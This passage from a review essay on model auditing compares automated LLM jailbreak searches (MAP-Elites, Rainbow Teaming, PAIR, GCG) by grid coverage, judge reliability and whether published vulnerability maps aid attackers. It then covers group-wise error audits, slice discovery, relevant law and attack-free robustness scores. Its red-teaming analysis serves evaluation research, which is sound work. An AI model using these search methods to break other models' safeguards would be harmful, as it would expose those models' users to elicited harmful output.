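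Random prompts filled 5.3% of the grid on Llama-3-8B, 0.8% on GPT-OSS-20B and 5.0% on GPT-5-Mini, while MAP-Elites filled 63%, 36% and 72%. This is good evidence that storing and mutating prompts spreads a search across more of the grid. MAP-Elites had a less clear advantage over the purpose-built attacks. On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR covered more of the grid than MAP-Elites did, even though PAIR isn't designed to cover the grid and half of the MAP-Elites mutations move prompts along the axes that define coverage.

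The figures for GCG also contain an error. On Llama-3-8B, GCG filled 7.2% of the grid, or 45 cells, yet the paper reports 173 vulnerable cells. The claim in the abstract that GCG, PAIR and TAP cannot provide maps of this kind is also too strong, since Munshi and colleagues plotted the results of all three on their grid. PAIR and TAP pursue one harmful request at a time, so they don't cover many types of prompt on their own, but an auditor could run them once for each cell.

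*Rainbow Teaming* compares its method with PAIR on a more neutral test, a list of 100 specific harmful behaviours. Samvelyan and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts with their method and 2,000 with PAIR, using the same language model for both. According to Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, their method elicited 41 of the behaviours and PAIR elicited 11. This result favours the grid search, though the number of successes depended heavily on the judge.

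### How much depends on the judge

When the benchmark's own classifier was the judge, the same Rainbow Teaming prompts elicited 7 behaviours instead of 41. PAIR, using the same language model to write its prompts, fell to 1, so Rainbow Teaming still ranked higher. But an auditor deciding whether a model is fit for release would draw very different conclusions from 7 behaviours than from 41.

A similar gap appeared in a test of cybersecurity prompts, where an automatic judge rated every stored prompt a success on all four target models, while human experts accepted between 80% and 94%. When Munshi and colleagues replaced their ten-category score with a toxicity classifier, the number of vulnerable cells on Llama-3-8B fell from 370 to 288, although the search filled almost as many cells as before. They attribute the drop to harmful answers in a neutral or technical tone, which such classifiers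 tend to miss.

Human judgment isn't a perfect standard either. On 100 pairs of prompts and responses in the Rainbow Teaming study, human annotators agreed with each other 83% of the time, with GPT-4 81% of the time and with Llama Guard 78% of the time. A judge can therefore be about as reliable as a person on a random sample and still mislead a search, because the search keeps the prompts the judge rates highest, including those it rates highly by mistake.

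### A dark cell shows that a failure exists

A MAP-Elites cell keeps the worst result found. On Llama-3-8B, the search by Munshi and colleagues made an average of about 38 attempts per filled cell. If only 5% of the prompts belonging in a cell would get a harmful answer, the chance of at least one success in 38 independent attempts would be 1 − 0.95³⁸, or about 86%, so the cell would most likely look the same on the map as one where every prompt works. The worst result is the right measure for a safety team that wants to know whether any attack works, but not for estimating how often users or attackers will succeed.

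Chance also pushes the scores up. The target models' answers were somewhat random, and the published algorithm scores each new prompt only once. A prompt that happened to get an unusually harmful answer keeps its high score until another prompt beats it. An auditor can correct for this with little extra computation by sending each stored prompt again, perhaps 20 times, and recording how often it gets a harmful answer. To estimate how common failures are in a cell, the auditor would also need to draw new prompts from that cell without selecting for success.

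Neighbouring cells are not independent evidence, because the program often fills a cell by slightly changing a prompt from elsewhere on the grid. A large dark region may therefore contain many versions of one attack. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed a filter that discards new prompts too similar to their parents, the share of successful prompts rose from 92% to 99%. But the prompts became much more alike, because the search reused the same effective ones in many cells. The published algorithm for *Manifold of Failure* has no such filter, so some of the smoothness that Munshi and colleagues attribute to the model may come from how the search copies prompts.

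### An empty cell is unknown, not safe

The *Manifold of Failure* heatmaps use white for safe, but the paper describes the part of GPT-OSS-20B's map with indirect requests as "largely unexplored or safe", which leaves unclear whether those prompts were tested. If the 231 empty cells on Llama-3-8B's map could be either unexplored or safe, between 59% and 96% of the whole grid is vulnerable. For GPT-OSS-20B, with 398 empty cells, the range is 23% to 87%. These two ranges overlap, so the maps alone are not enough to tell which model is vulnerable to more types of framing. For GPT-5-Mini, the range is 0% to 28%.

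Some cells may be empty because the program discarded the prompts it tried there. A prompt's position depends on its wording, so random prompts should land in about the same number of cells for every model. But they filled 33 cells on Llama-3-8B, 31 on GPT-5-Mini and only 5 on GPT-OSS-20B. The settings include an unexplained "empty-cell quality threshold" of 0.05. If the program stores nothing when a response scores below 0.05, GPT-OSS-20B's map would leave out many of the prompts the model refused, and the 64.3% figure would overstate how often the model failed in the cells the search reached.

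Other cells may be hard to reach because of how GPT-5-Mini, the model that places the prompts, rates them. Llama-3-8B's map has narrow bands of low scores at authority levels of about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80, which Munshi and colleagues interpret as levels at which the model's response to authority changes. But the bands could also come from rounding, since language models asked for a number between 0 and 1 tend to give a round one. If GPT-5-Mini rated authority only in multiples of 0.05, no prompt could land in the rows just below 0.40, 0.60 or 0.80, and a plot that shows empty cells as white would have pale bands near those levels. GPT-5-Mini can't have rounded every rating on both axes this way, because that would leave at most 441 reachable cells and its own map has 452 filled. Testing Llama-3-8B on prompts written for those rows would show whether the bands are real.

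Munshi and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the filled cells to predict the scores of the empty ones. An auditor can use such predictions to decide where to search next, but not as a substitute for testing.

### Why does GPT-5-Mini stop at exactly 0.50?

Munshi and colleagues take GPT-5-Mini's ceiling of 0.50 as a sign of a "qualitatively stronger alignment mechanism". A round number is suspicious, however, when it is also half the scale. Each judge gives both a verdict, safe or unsafe, and a confidence score. The settings say that the program combines them with a weight of 0.5, labelled "vote vs. probability mean". The paper prints no formula, but a natural reading is

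score = 0.5 · V + 0.5 · P

where V is the share of judges who vote "unsafe" and P is the average of their confidence scores. If neither judge votes "unsafe", V is zero and the score cannot exceed 0.50, whatever P is. The ceiling would then belong to the scoring rule, and any model whose answers both judges considered safe would have it.

GPT-5-Mini's mean of 0.47 is odd under this formula because P would have to average 0.94, meaning that the judges called the answers safe while rating them as almost certainly harmful. The judges may have reported confidence in their own verdicts instead. A refusal that both judges confidently called safe would then score close to 0.50 instead of close to 0, and the "moderate" deviation across GPT-5-Mini's map would reflect the judges' confidence rather than moderately harmful answers.

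GCG's results give some support to a scoring effect, because its highest score on GPT-OSS-20B was also exactly 0.50, although the same model reached 1.00 under MAP-Elites. The scores near zero on GPT-OSS-20B's map count against this explanation unless the plot drew empty cells as zeros, because confident "safe" verdicts could not produce such scores. A split between the judges could also give 0.50, if one was certain that an answer was unsafe and the other was certain that it was safe, but they would have to split this way repeatedly and never agree on a failure.

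If neither judge ever voted "unsafe", GPT-5-Mini did resist the attack well, and the scoring effect changes only what a score of 0.50 means. Scores in the upper half of the scale are possible, since five other models reached at least 0.97 in shorter runs, on maps that partly overlapped. But the count of zero vulnerable cells depends on a threshold that excludes 0.50, and many scores on the map are at or just below that value. Publishing the votes and the confidence scores separately would show whether either judge ever voted "unsafe".

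Another reason for caution about this result is that GPT-5-Mini also rewrote the prompts used to attack all three models, so it was largely tested on prompts it had not refused to write.

### A flat map from a coarse judge

Mitra reached a similar ceiling with a different grid. Its axes were six attack strategies, six ways of encoding the text (including simple ciphers and no encoding) and six length ranges, which gives 216 cells. On most models, the search ran for 30 generations of 30 attacks. A simple program judged the answers by looking for typical refusal phrases, and it scored ambiguous answers 0.4.

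GPT-4o-mini was most vulnerable to hypothetical scenarios and imitated multi-turn conversations written in a cipher. Gemini 2.0 Flash was most vulnerable to direct requests in a cipher and to imitated conversations with numbers in place of letters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.4 for every strategy. Mitra does not conclude that the model is immune, and suggests that because it tended to redirect the conversation politely, no prompt looked better than any other and the search had nothing to guide it. Small differences between answers might still have guided the search if the judge had compared them in pairs, as in Rainbow Teaming.

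These profiles are weak evidence of actual harm. Every attack used the same vague placeholder instead of a specific harmful request, so a model could comply without providing anything dangerous. In a sample of 50 responses, the judge misclassified about 12%, mostly by labeling ambiguous answers as refusals.

The search filled 36 of the 216 cells. For a fixed request, the strategy and encoding largely determine a prompt's length, so many combinations of strategy, encoding and length may be impossible to produce. Adding an axis makes a map look more detailed, but it may mostly add cells that no prompt can fill.

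### Attackers can read the map too

Munshi and colleagues want maps like theirs to become a standard part of safety evaluation, so that developers can repair particular weak regions and check whether old weaknesses have returned in a new version. They acknowledge that attackers could use the same maps. As a precaution, they publish the overall maps and the search program but withhold the best prompt from each cell. They argue that this gives an attacker no more than existing red-teaming benchmarks do.

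Samvelyan and colleagues, who also used their prompts as training data for a safer model, argue instead that their search is likely to appeal less to attackers than simpler methods do. It needs a lot of computing power and is unlikely to produce a prompt for one specific purpose, such as a fake news story about a particular politician.

Neither argument rules out misuse. Anyone who can query a model can run a published search program on it, so withholding the prompts mainly forces an attacker to repeat the search. Publishing the overall map shortens that search by showing which framings to try first. A developer can avoid helping attackers this way by keeping the map private until the repair is finished, but outside researchers then can't check whether its empty cells were ever tested.

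## The case for standard audits: errors on ordinary data, broken down by group

An attack can show that a model fails on some input, but not how often anyone will send that input. The case for standard audits starts from this gap. Most people who use a model aren't trying to break it, so if all errors cost about the same, most of the harm will come from errors on ordinary inputs. As a formula:

expected harm = sum over groups of (group's share of inputs × error rate × cost of an error)

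A representative sample of the inputs the model will receive in use gives an estimate of each group's share of those inputs and its error rate. An attack estimates neither, because the attacker's program selects inputs that the model gets wrong. Franco's high success rate on requests about psychological manipulation doesn't show how many people make such requests, or how many reword them until they work. Some errors an attack produces may also be too fragile to matter outside the test. Crawford and colleagues undid many such errors with ordinary crops and flips.

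### Error rates by known group

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, carried out the best-known audit by group. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries, and a dermatologist provided the skin-type labels. They then tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. *Gender Shades* reports these error rates:

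| Group | Share of people | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.1% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Microsoft's program was right 93.7% of the time. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the test set, and the program was wrong about 20.8% of them, so they accounted for about 4.4 of its 6.3 percentage points of error. Splitting the results only by gender or only by skin color would have understated the problem, since the error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people.

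The paper defines the error rate as 1 minus the positive predictive value, which would make it the share of a program's answers that were wrong. But the paper also reports that darker-skinned women accounted for 61% to 72% of all errors, which fits only if the error rate is the share of people misclassified. The Face++ figure for lighter-skinned women looks like a misprint, because the paper's 4.7% error rate for all lighter-skinned people implies about 9.8% for the women. Neither problem affects the main finding.

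Poor photographs could have explained some of the gap, since the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less varied poses than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, which were of comparable quality and included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. Microsoft's program made no errors on the men or lighter-skinned women in this group, but misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women.

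These portraits are not a representative sample of the photographs that customers send to such programs. Buolamwini and Gebru call them an optimistic choice and expect higher error rates on less controlled images. They also balanced the groups on purpose. In IJB-A, an older face dataset, only 4.4% of the people are darker-skinned women. A test set of 1,000 people with that mix would contain 44 darker-skinned women, and if a program misclassified nine of them, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate would run from about 11% to 35%. An auditor does better to measure each group's error rate on a balanced set and then weight the rates by how often each group appears in use.

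### Searching for groups that nobody named

An audit by known group can find a weakness only if somebody recorded the relevant property. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Some learned to look for chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. These models often made mistakes on patients without a drain, whose collapsed lungs might still need treatment. The records may not show which X-rays contain a drain, in which case an auditor can't sort the errors by it.

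Slice discovery is an automatic search for such groups. Domino, one of the standard methods, works in three steps, and the auditor has to add a fourth:

1. Embed the inputs. A model such as CLIP, trained on images with captions, turns each image into a list of numbers. It does the same with phrases, so that an image and a phrase that describes it end up close together.
2. Cluster the inputs by their embeddings, their true labels and the answers of the model under audit.
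3. Describe each cluster by finding the phrase whose embedding fits it best.
4. Collect new inputs that match the description, and measure whether the model really does worse on them.

The clustering step assumes that each input i belongs to one of several slices Sⱼ. The program adjusts the slices to make this total as large as possible:

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

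Here zᵢ is the input's embedding, yᵢ its true label and ŷᵢ the model's answer. The total is high when the members of each slice look alike, share a true label and get the same answer from the model. If the shared answer differs from the shared label, the slice consists mostly of errors of one kind.

The number γ sets how much labels and answers count compared with appearance. Suppose the model answered "bird" for an image, and "bird" makes up 80% of the answers in one slice and 20% in another. With γ = 1, the answer favours the first slice by 4 to 1. With γ = 10, the ratio is 4¹⁰, about a million to one, so the image will go to the first slice unless its appearance favours the other even more strongly. A high γ therefore groups errors that are more alike in label and answer but may have little else in common.

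To describe a slice, Domino averages the embeddings of its members and subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class. This removes what the whole class shares, so the result for a slice of cars photographed at night should match the word "night" better than "car". Domino needs only the model's answers, so an outside auditor with black-box access can use it.

### Tests on weak groups with known labels

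Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a model and a known weak slice. They created the weaknesses by making a subgroup rare in the training data, tying the correct answer to an irrelevant feature, or giving a subgroup many wrong labels. Domino found the weak slice in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For slices tied to an irrelevant feature in natural images, simply sorting inputs by true and predicted label worked better than Domino's clustering.

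Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, compared six methods on four datasets with known weak groups. Their own method, CB-SLICE, works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict properties that people can understand, such as a bird's size, and then use only these properties to choose a class. CB-SLICE takes the inputs that the model got wrong, finds the properties that most affect its answers, and clusters the errors by how the model predicted those properties. The table gives the share of the ten highest-ranked inputs in the best-matching cluster that belonged to the known weak group:

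| Weak groups | K-means, ordinary network | Domino, ordinary network | Domino, concept model | CB-SLICE, concept model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds on water, water birds on land | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Blond men, women in heavy make-up | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Unusual pairs of digits | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

K-means clusters inputs by appearance alone, and its low scores show that a search for weak groups needs to use the model's errors. The ten highest-ranked inputs can make a cluster look more accurate than it is. On the bird photographs, about half of Domino's top ten for the ordinary network came from the right group, but only 5% of the whole cluster did. An auditor would correctly guess the problem from the first few images, but a developer who retrained the model on the whole cluster would mostly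 be using the wrong ones.

CB-SLICE's clusters were much purer, partly because it clusters only errors, which are more common in the weak groups. The method also requires labels for all the relevant properties and works only on concept bottleneck models. To use it on an ordinary network, the auditor would have to train a concept bottleneck model as a stand-in, and the clusters would contain the stand-in's errors.

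Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) object in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* that a method scores well on tests like these only by finding groups that somebody has already labelled. They propose scoring a cluster by how many of its members are among each other's nearest neighbours, which requires no group labels. Their program looks for clusters that score high on this measure and have a high average loss. On rare slices in Domino's benchmark, 61.1% of the program's top ten inputs belonged to the known slice, compared with 52.5% of Domino's.

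### Hidden groups in medical images

Hospitals usually compare a model's accuracy across recorded attributes, such as age and sex. To see what this misses, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, applied a version of Domino to chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. They left the true labels out of the clustering so that a hospital could also run it on new patients without a confirmed diagnosis.

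In one experiment, researchers added two artefacts to X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, and made both more common in patients with the disease. They treated the lines as known and the tag as hidden. Comparing accuracy on X-rays with and without the lines did not reveal the much larger accuracy gap that the tags caused. A clustering method that used no information about either artefact found subgroups whose accuracy matched that of the hidden groups.

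The results on unaltered images are more striking but harder to interpret. For a model that detects enlarged hearts, the search found subgroups with accuracy below 60%, compared with around 90% for most subgroups. Grouping the images by any of the 20 recorded attributes did not reveal such weak groups. Among the skin lesions, the search found a subgroup of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions on which the model was right only 5% of the time.

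The method itself may have produced much of this gap. To score so low, the model must have called at least 680 of the 721 benign lesions malignant, and the clustering weighted the model's answers heavily (γ = 50). When malignancy is rare, a cluster of lesions that the model flagged as malignant will have low accuracy, whatever the lesions look like. Groups defined by age or sex mix flagged and unflagged lesions, so their accuracy is unlikely to fall as low. The discovered subgroups matched lesion colour and size well, but splitting the lesions by those attributes alone did not reproduce the gap, which also suggests that the model's answers caused much of it. A fairer comparison would split the recorded groups by the model's answer too, and would account for the number of groups, since the gap between the best and worst of 15 clusters can be large by chance.

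### Can people tell what a slice means?

A cluster is useful only if someone can work out what its members share and use this to predict further failures. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 computer science students. The students looked at sets of 20 photographs from Domino, from a similar method called PlaneSpot, or from a random selection of a model's errors, without knowing which. For each set, they described a group on which they thought the model did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then found photographs that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object in general.

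The descriptions were correct 73% of the time for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Slice discovery can therefore help people predict failures.

The students could not tell a correct description from a wrong one by how well it fitted the photographs. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs from Domino or PlaneSpot were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of such sets. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods pick out the errors within a group and leave out its correct answers. If a model misses a few giraffes behind fences but finds most of them, a cluster of the missed ones will make the model look weak on giraffes behind fences. Yu and colleagues' compactness score may have the same limitation, since it measures how close together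 a cluster's members are, not how the model does on the rest of the group.

Different people also drew different conclusions from the same photographs. Three students looked at each set, and for sets from Domino and PlaneSpot, all three agreed on the meaning only 25% of the time and all three disagreed 30% of the time. A developer should therefore test a description on new data before paying for more training examples or delaying a release because of it.

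### When a standard audit and an attack disagree

An invented example shows how the two approaches can rank the same groups in opposite order. A bank uses a model to read the amounts on cheques and tests it on 1,000 printed and 1,000 handwritten ones. It then attacks every cheque by adding faint marks within a fixed perturbation budget:

| | Printed | Handwritten |
|---|---|---|
| Misread without an attack | 40 (4%) | 120 (12%) |
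| Correct answers that the attack flipped | 600 of 960 (62.5%) | 88 of 880 (10%) |
| Total wrong under attack | 640 (64%) | 208 (20.8%) |

In the standard audit, the model is three times as likely to misread a handwritten cheque as a printed one, but under attack it is far weaker on printed cheques. Both results are correct. The standard audit shows which cheques the bank will misread most often in normal business, and the attack shows which kind a forger could exploit most easily.

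To decide which weakness to repair first, the bank needs to know how common attacks are. If a share q of the cheques in each group carries an attack, the error rates are 4% + 60%·q for printed cheques and 12% + 8.8%·q for handwritten ones. The two rates are equal when q is about 15.6%. If one cheque in 1,000 carries an attack, the rates are 4.06% and 12.01%, almost the same as without attacks.

Counting the cost of each error could reverse this conclusion. An ordinary misreading may take a clerk two minutes to correct, while a successful forgery may cost the bank thousands of pounds. With one attack per 1,000 cheques, errors on printed cheques do more total harm if an error on an attacked cheque costs more than about 185 times as much as an ordinary error. A forger who knows that printed cheques are weaker against attack will also send mostly those, so the share of attacks won't stay the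 same in both groups.

### What the law requires

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers who use automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test those tools for bias every year. The city's rules require results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. These results compare how often a tool selects people from each group, not how often it is wrong about them. The law does not require auditors to attack the tool.

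The European Union's AI Act sets rules on accuracy and resistance to attacks for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many tools for hiring, credit and biometric identification. *Annex IV*, in the European Commission's text, requires technical documentation to include the system's accuracy for the specific people or groups on whom it is meant to be used. *Article 13*, in the Commission's version of July 2026, requires the system's instructions to give its performance for such groups too, but only "when appropriate".

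*Article 15*, published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their vulnerabilities. It also requires providers to take measures against adversarial examples where appropriate, but it does not require attack results by group. On this wording, a provider could report accuracy for each group but only one figure for robustness, which would hide the differences in robustness between groups that Nanda and colleagues looked for.

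None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. It did so partly because the technical standards for compliance were late. Auditors often can't sort errors by group without sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity. The regulation also lets more developers and users of AI process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

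General-purpose models, including large language models, come under different rules. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines Articles 15 and 55 as sources of duties to withstand disruption. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing. It has applied since 2 August 2025, according to Eduverse's copy of the consolidated law, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Article 55 does not require providers to break the results down by type of prompt or user.

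### What a test set leaves out

Supporters of attacking the model first can reply that the way a representative test set is built leaves out rare inputs and deliberate attacks. If one input in 100,000 is dangerous in a particular way, a random test set of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. A deliberate attack may not exist yet when the auditor collects the data, because the attacker designs it by studying the finished model. Past data is also a poor guide to how common an attack will be, since one that works can spread quickly once somebody publishes it.

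Slice discovery doesn't solve this problem because it only sorts inputs that are already in the data. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like Domino could give developers a false sense of security about slices it fails to find. Johnson and colleagues left 44 of the 180 descriptions out of their main result because they could not find at least 15 matching photographs for each. Weaknesses on rare inputs may therefore be the hardest to confirm on ordinary data.

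A developer can collect more examples of a rare group, as Buolamwini and Gebru did, but only after somebody has thought to check that group. An attack can find inputs that are missing from the data, though it is better at finding ones that someone would make deliberately than ones that occur naturally. A search for small pixel changes can find a pattern that makes a model misread a stop sign, but it won't produce a photograph of a stop sign covered in snow.

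Some attacks are also much more realistic than others. The drawn-on stubble and make-up that Sarridis and colleagues tested imitate something a child could do before an age check, and a test set of ordinary faces would contain few examples of this. A pixel pattern that requires white-box access is a less likely threat if the developer keeps the model's parameters secret. The case for attacking first is strongest when the auditor can name somebody willing and able to carry out the attack.

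## The case for scoring vulnerability without attacks

A failed attack does not prove that an input is safe, and weak attacks or badly chosen settings can make a model look much more robust than it is, according to *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026). Strong attacks are slow, and their results depend on which inputs the auditor tests. Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, ranked ImageNet models with AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, on random samples of 10,000 images. These rankings had an average correlation of 0.907 with the ranking on all 50,000 images.

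Some researchers therefore propose calculating vulnerability from the model's response to unaltered inputs. Ideally, this would give a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer, which would also cover attacks not yet invented. But *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) reports that exact proofs are practical only for networks with up to about 100,000 activations (the numbers a network computes between input and output). Faster methods give conservative bounds and still don't scale well to large networks. Most proposals instead use a score that needs only one or a few passes through the model.

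### A margin for each class

GREAT Score starts from the model's confidence in each class, a number between 0 and 1. The score of one image is

g(x) = √(π/2) · max(confidence in the correct class − highest confidence in any other class, 0)

If a model gives a photograph of a cat 0.70 for "cat" and 0.50 for "dog", the margin is 0.20. Multiplying the margin by √(π/2), about 1.253, gives a score of 0.25. A wrong answer scores zero. Li and colleagues average the scores over artificial images from a generator, a program trained to imitate the real data. An outside auditor can compute this average with black-box access if the model reports its confidence. On 500 generated images, the scoring was 800 to 2,000 times faster than AutoAttack.

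Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, average the same quantity separately for each class. With Ωₖ for the score of class k, K for the number of classes and Ω̄ for the mean of the class scores, their main measures are:

- gap = highest Ωₖ − lowest Ωₖ
- Gini coefficient = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Ωᵢ − Ωⱼ| / (2K² · Ω̄)
- worst-class score = lowest Ωₖ

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is zero if all classes have the same score. Here are two invented models with three classes:

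| | Car | Ship | Cat | Mean | Gap | Gini | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Model 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

For model 1, the three pairs of classes differ by 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40. The double sum counts each pair twice, so the Gini coefficient is 2.0 / (2 · 9 · 0.40) = 0.28. Every class in model 2 scores half as much as in model 1, so the gap is halved and the Gini coefficient is unchanged, even though every class is weaker.

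### Do more robust models treat classes less equally?

Shah and colleagues scored 22 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of models built to resist attacks. Of these, 17 classify CIFAR-10 images and five classify ImageNet images. "Cat" was the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models (76%), and "dog" was the weakest in the other four. Because developers trained these models differently, Shah and colleagues attribute the pattern to the data, in which cats and dogs look alike. Ordinary classification error may explain part of the pattern, because every misclassified cat image gets a score of zero.

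Models with higher average scores also tend to have larger gaps between classes, which range from 0.11 to 0.43 on CIFAR-10. Shah and colleagues interpret this as a tension between robustness and fairness, but by their other two measures, fairness appears to improve with robustness. The five CIFAR-10 models with the highest average scores have the five lowest Gini coefficients and the five highest worst-class scores. On ImageNet, the model with the highest average has the largest gap but also the lowest Gini coefficient. The gaps grow mostly because all the scores grow, as in the invented example. The weakest class tends to be better protected in the more robust models.

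Sampling error also makes the gap between classes uncertain. With 1,000 images per class, Shah and colleagues calculate that all ten class scores are within 0.069 of their true values with 95% probability, so the gap between two classes' scores could be off by twice as much, or about 0.14. Three CIFAR-10 models have gaps smaller than that. These gaps are probably real, since the bound is cautious, but the bound alone does not prove it. Two ImageNet models had a worst-class score of 0.000, which means they got nearly every image in that class wrong or barely right. A standard audit would also have found most such failures.

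### What the certificate covers

Li and colleagues present GREAT Score as a certified lower bound on boundary distance. Their theorem concerns an average over generated images and applies only to changes measured in straight-line distance. An average cannot guarantee a minimum distance for each image, because a class with a mean score of 0.3 may contain many images with a score of zero. But Li and colleagues also describe each generated image's score as a certified bound on that image's distance, and Shah and colleagues rely on this claim when they call each class's average certified.

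The linear classifier from the earlier example, f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, is a counterexample to the claim about single images. The point (1, 1) has a score of 2, which the usual sigmoid function converts to a confidence of 0.88 for "positive" and 0.12 for "negative". The margin is 0.76, so the supposed lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary is 0.95, but the true distance is 0.4. If a generator always produces this point, the bound on the average fails too, so the theorem does not hold as stated.

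The error is in one step of Li and colleagues' proof, which uses a result about how fast an average over random noise can change when the noise shifts. In their method, the noise is the set of random numbers fed to the generator, but the proof applies the result to changes in the finished image. The result would support a bound for a model that averages its outputs over noisy copies of each image, as in randomized smoothing, but GREAT Score runs the original model once on each image.

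The score can still be a useful estimate. On all 17 CIFAR-10 models, the average score was below the average change that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed, as a lower bound should be. Li and colleagues also scored six online face recognition services that label faces as male or female, and every one scored lower on people with glasses. They then attacked one of the six, DeepFace. Under attack, it correctly classified 65.8% of faces with glasses and 89.0% of those without, and 72.6% of young faces and 84.4% of old ones. The scores had ranked both pairs of groups in the same order. Shah and colleagues did not run a similar check on their class scores.

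*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) instead bounds the share of inputs that an attacker can flip, using a linear approximation of the model around each input. Its statistical guarantee applies to a fixed final layer and may not hold if the developer trained or selected that layer on the same sample used to estimate the bound. An auditor would therefore need separate data, and the bound would still depend on the linear approximation.

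### Calibrating the score with clean accuracy

An auditor can divide a model's raw outputs, called logits, by a number T, the temperature, before converting them into confidences. A higher T brings the confidences closer together. This changes the margin, and therefore the score, but not which class comes first, so the decision boundary stays the same. The choice of formula for confidence matters just as much. Li and colleagues tried four formulas, each at its best temperature, and the correlation between the resulting ranking of models and RobustBench's ranged from −0.50 to 0.90.

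They chose the temperature by running an attack. Shah and colleagues avoid this by choosing the temperature at which the ranking of models by score best matches their ranking by clean accuracy. They report that this raised the correlation with RobustBench's ranking from 0.66 to 0.87 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.90 to 1.00 on ImageNet. But the calibrated CIFAR-10 scores in their appendix correlate at only about 0.52 with RobustBench's robust accuracy, which is lower than without calibration. Either the reported correlation or the printed scores must be wrong.

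The method also assumes that more accurate models are more robust. Ngnawé and colleagues list clean and robust accuracy for nine of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.73, with large exceptions. Two models with similar clean accuracy, 90.8% and 90.3%, were right on 69.2% and 75.9% of attacked images, respectively. For the four ImageNet models that appear in both papers, the clean and robust rankings are identical, so a score that matches the RobustBench ranking perfectly may add little to clean accuracy.

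Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship may not hold across very different kinds of model. It clearly fails between ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network resisted attacks better than their ordinary one but was less accurate on clean images. An auditor testing whether a model with high clean accuracy is vulnerable should not calibrate the test on the assumption that accurate models are robust.

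### When the top two outputs rank inputs correctly

Ngnawé and colleagues make a more modest claim about a simpler score, the logit margin, which is the difference between a model's two highest logits. They call a model margin-consistent if, for every pair of inputs, the one with the smaller logit margin is also closer to the decision boundary. A two-class linear classifier has this property because an input's distance to the boundary is its logit margin divided by a constant.

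Their theorem states that a model is margin-consistent if and only if, for every perturbation budget, some threshold on the logit margin separates the inputs an attacker can flip from the rest. Suppose three inputs are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 from the boundary and have logit margins of 1, 3 and 7. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can flip only the first input, and a threshold of 2 separates it from the other two. If the first two logit margins were swapped, any threshold above the first input's margin would also be above the second's, so no threshold would work. The theorem does not show that any particular network is margin-consistent, so an auditor has to test for it.

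Ngnawé and colleagues tested 32 adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using an attack to estimate the boundary distance of each of 10,000 test images. They compared these distances with the logit margins using Kendall's τ, which is the share of image pairs that both measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For 30 models, τ was between 0.68 and 0.85, so the logit margin ordered roughly 84% to 93% of pairs correctly. To catch 95% of the images that an attack could flip with a budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255, an auditor using the margin would also have to flag 12% to 33% of the robust images.

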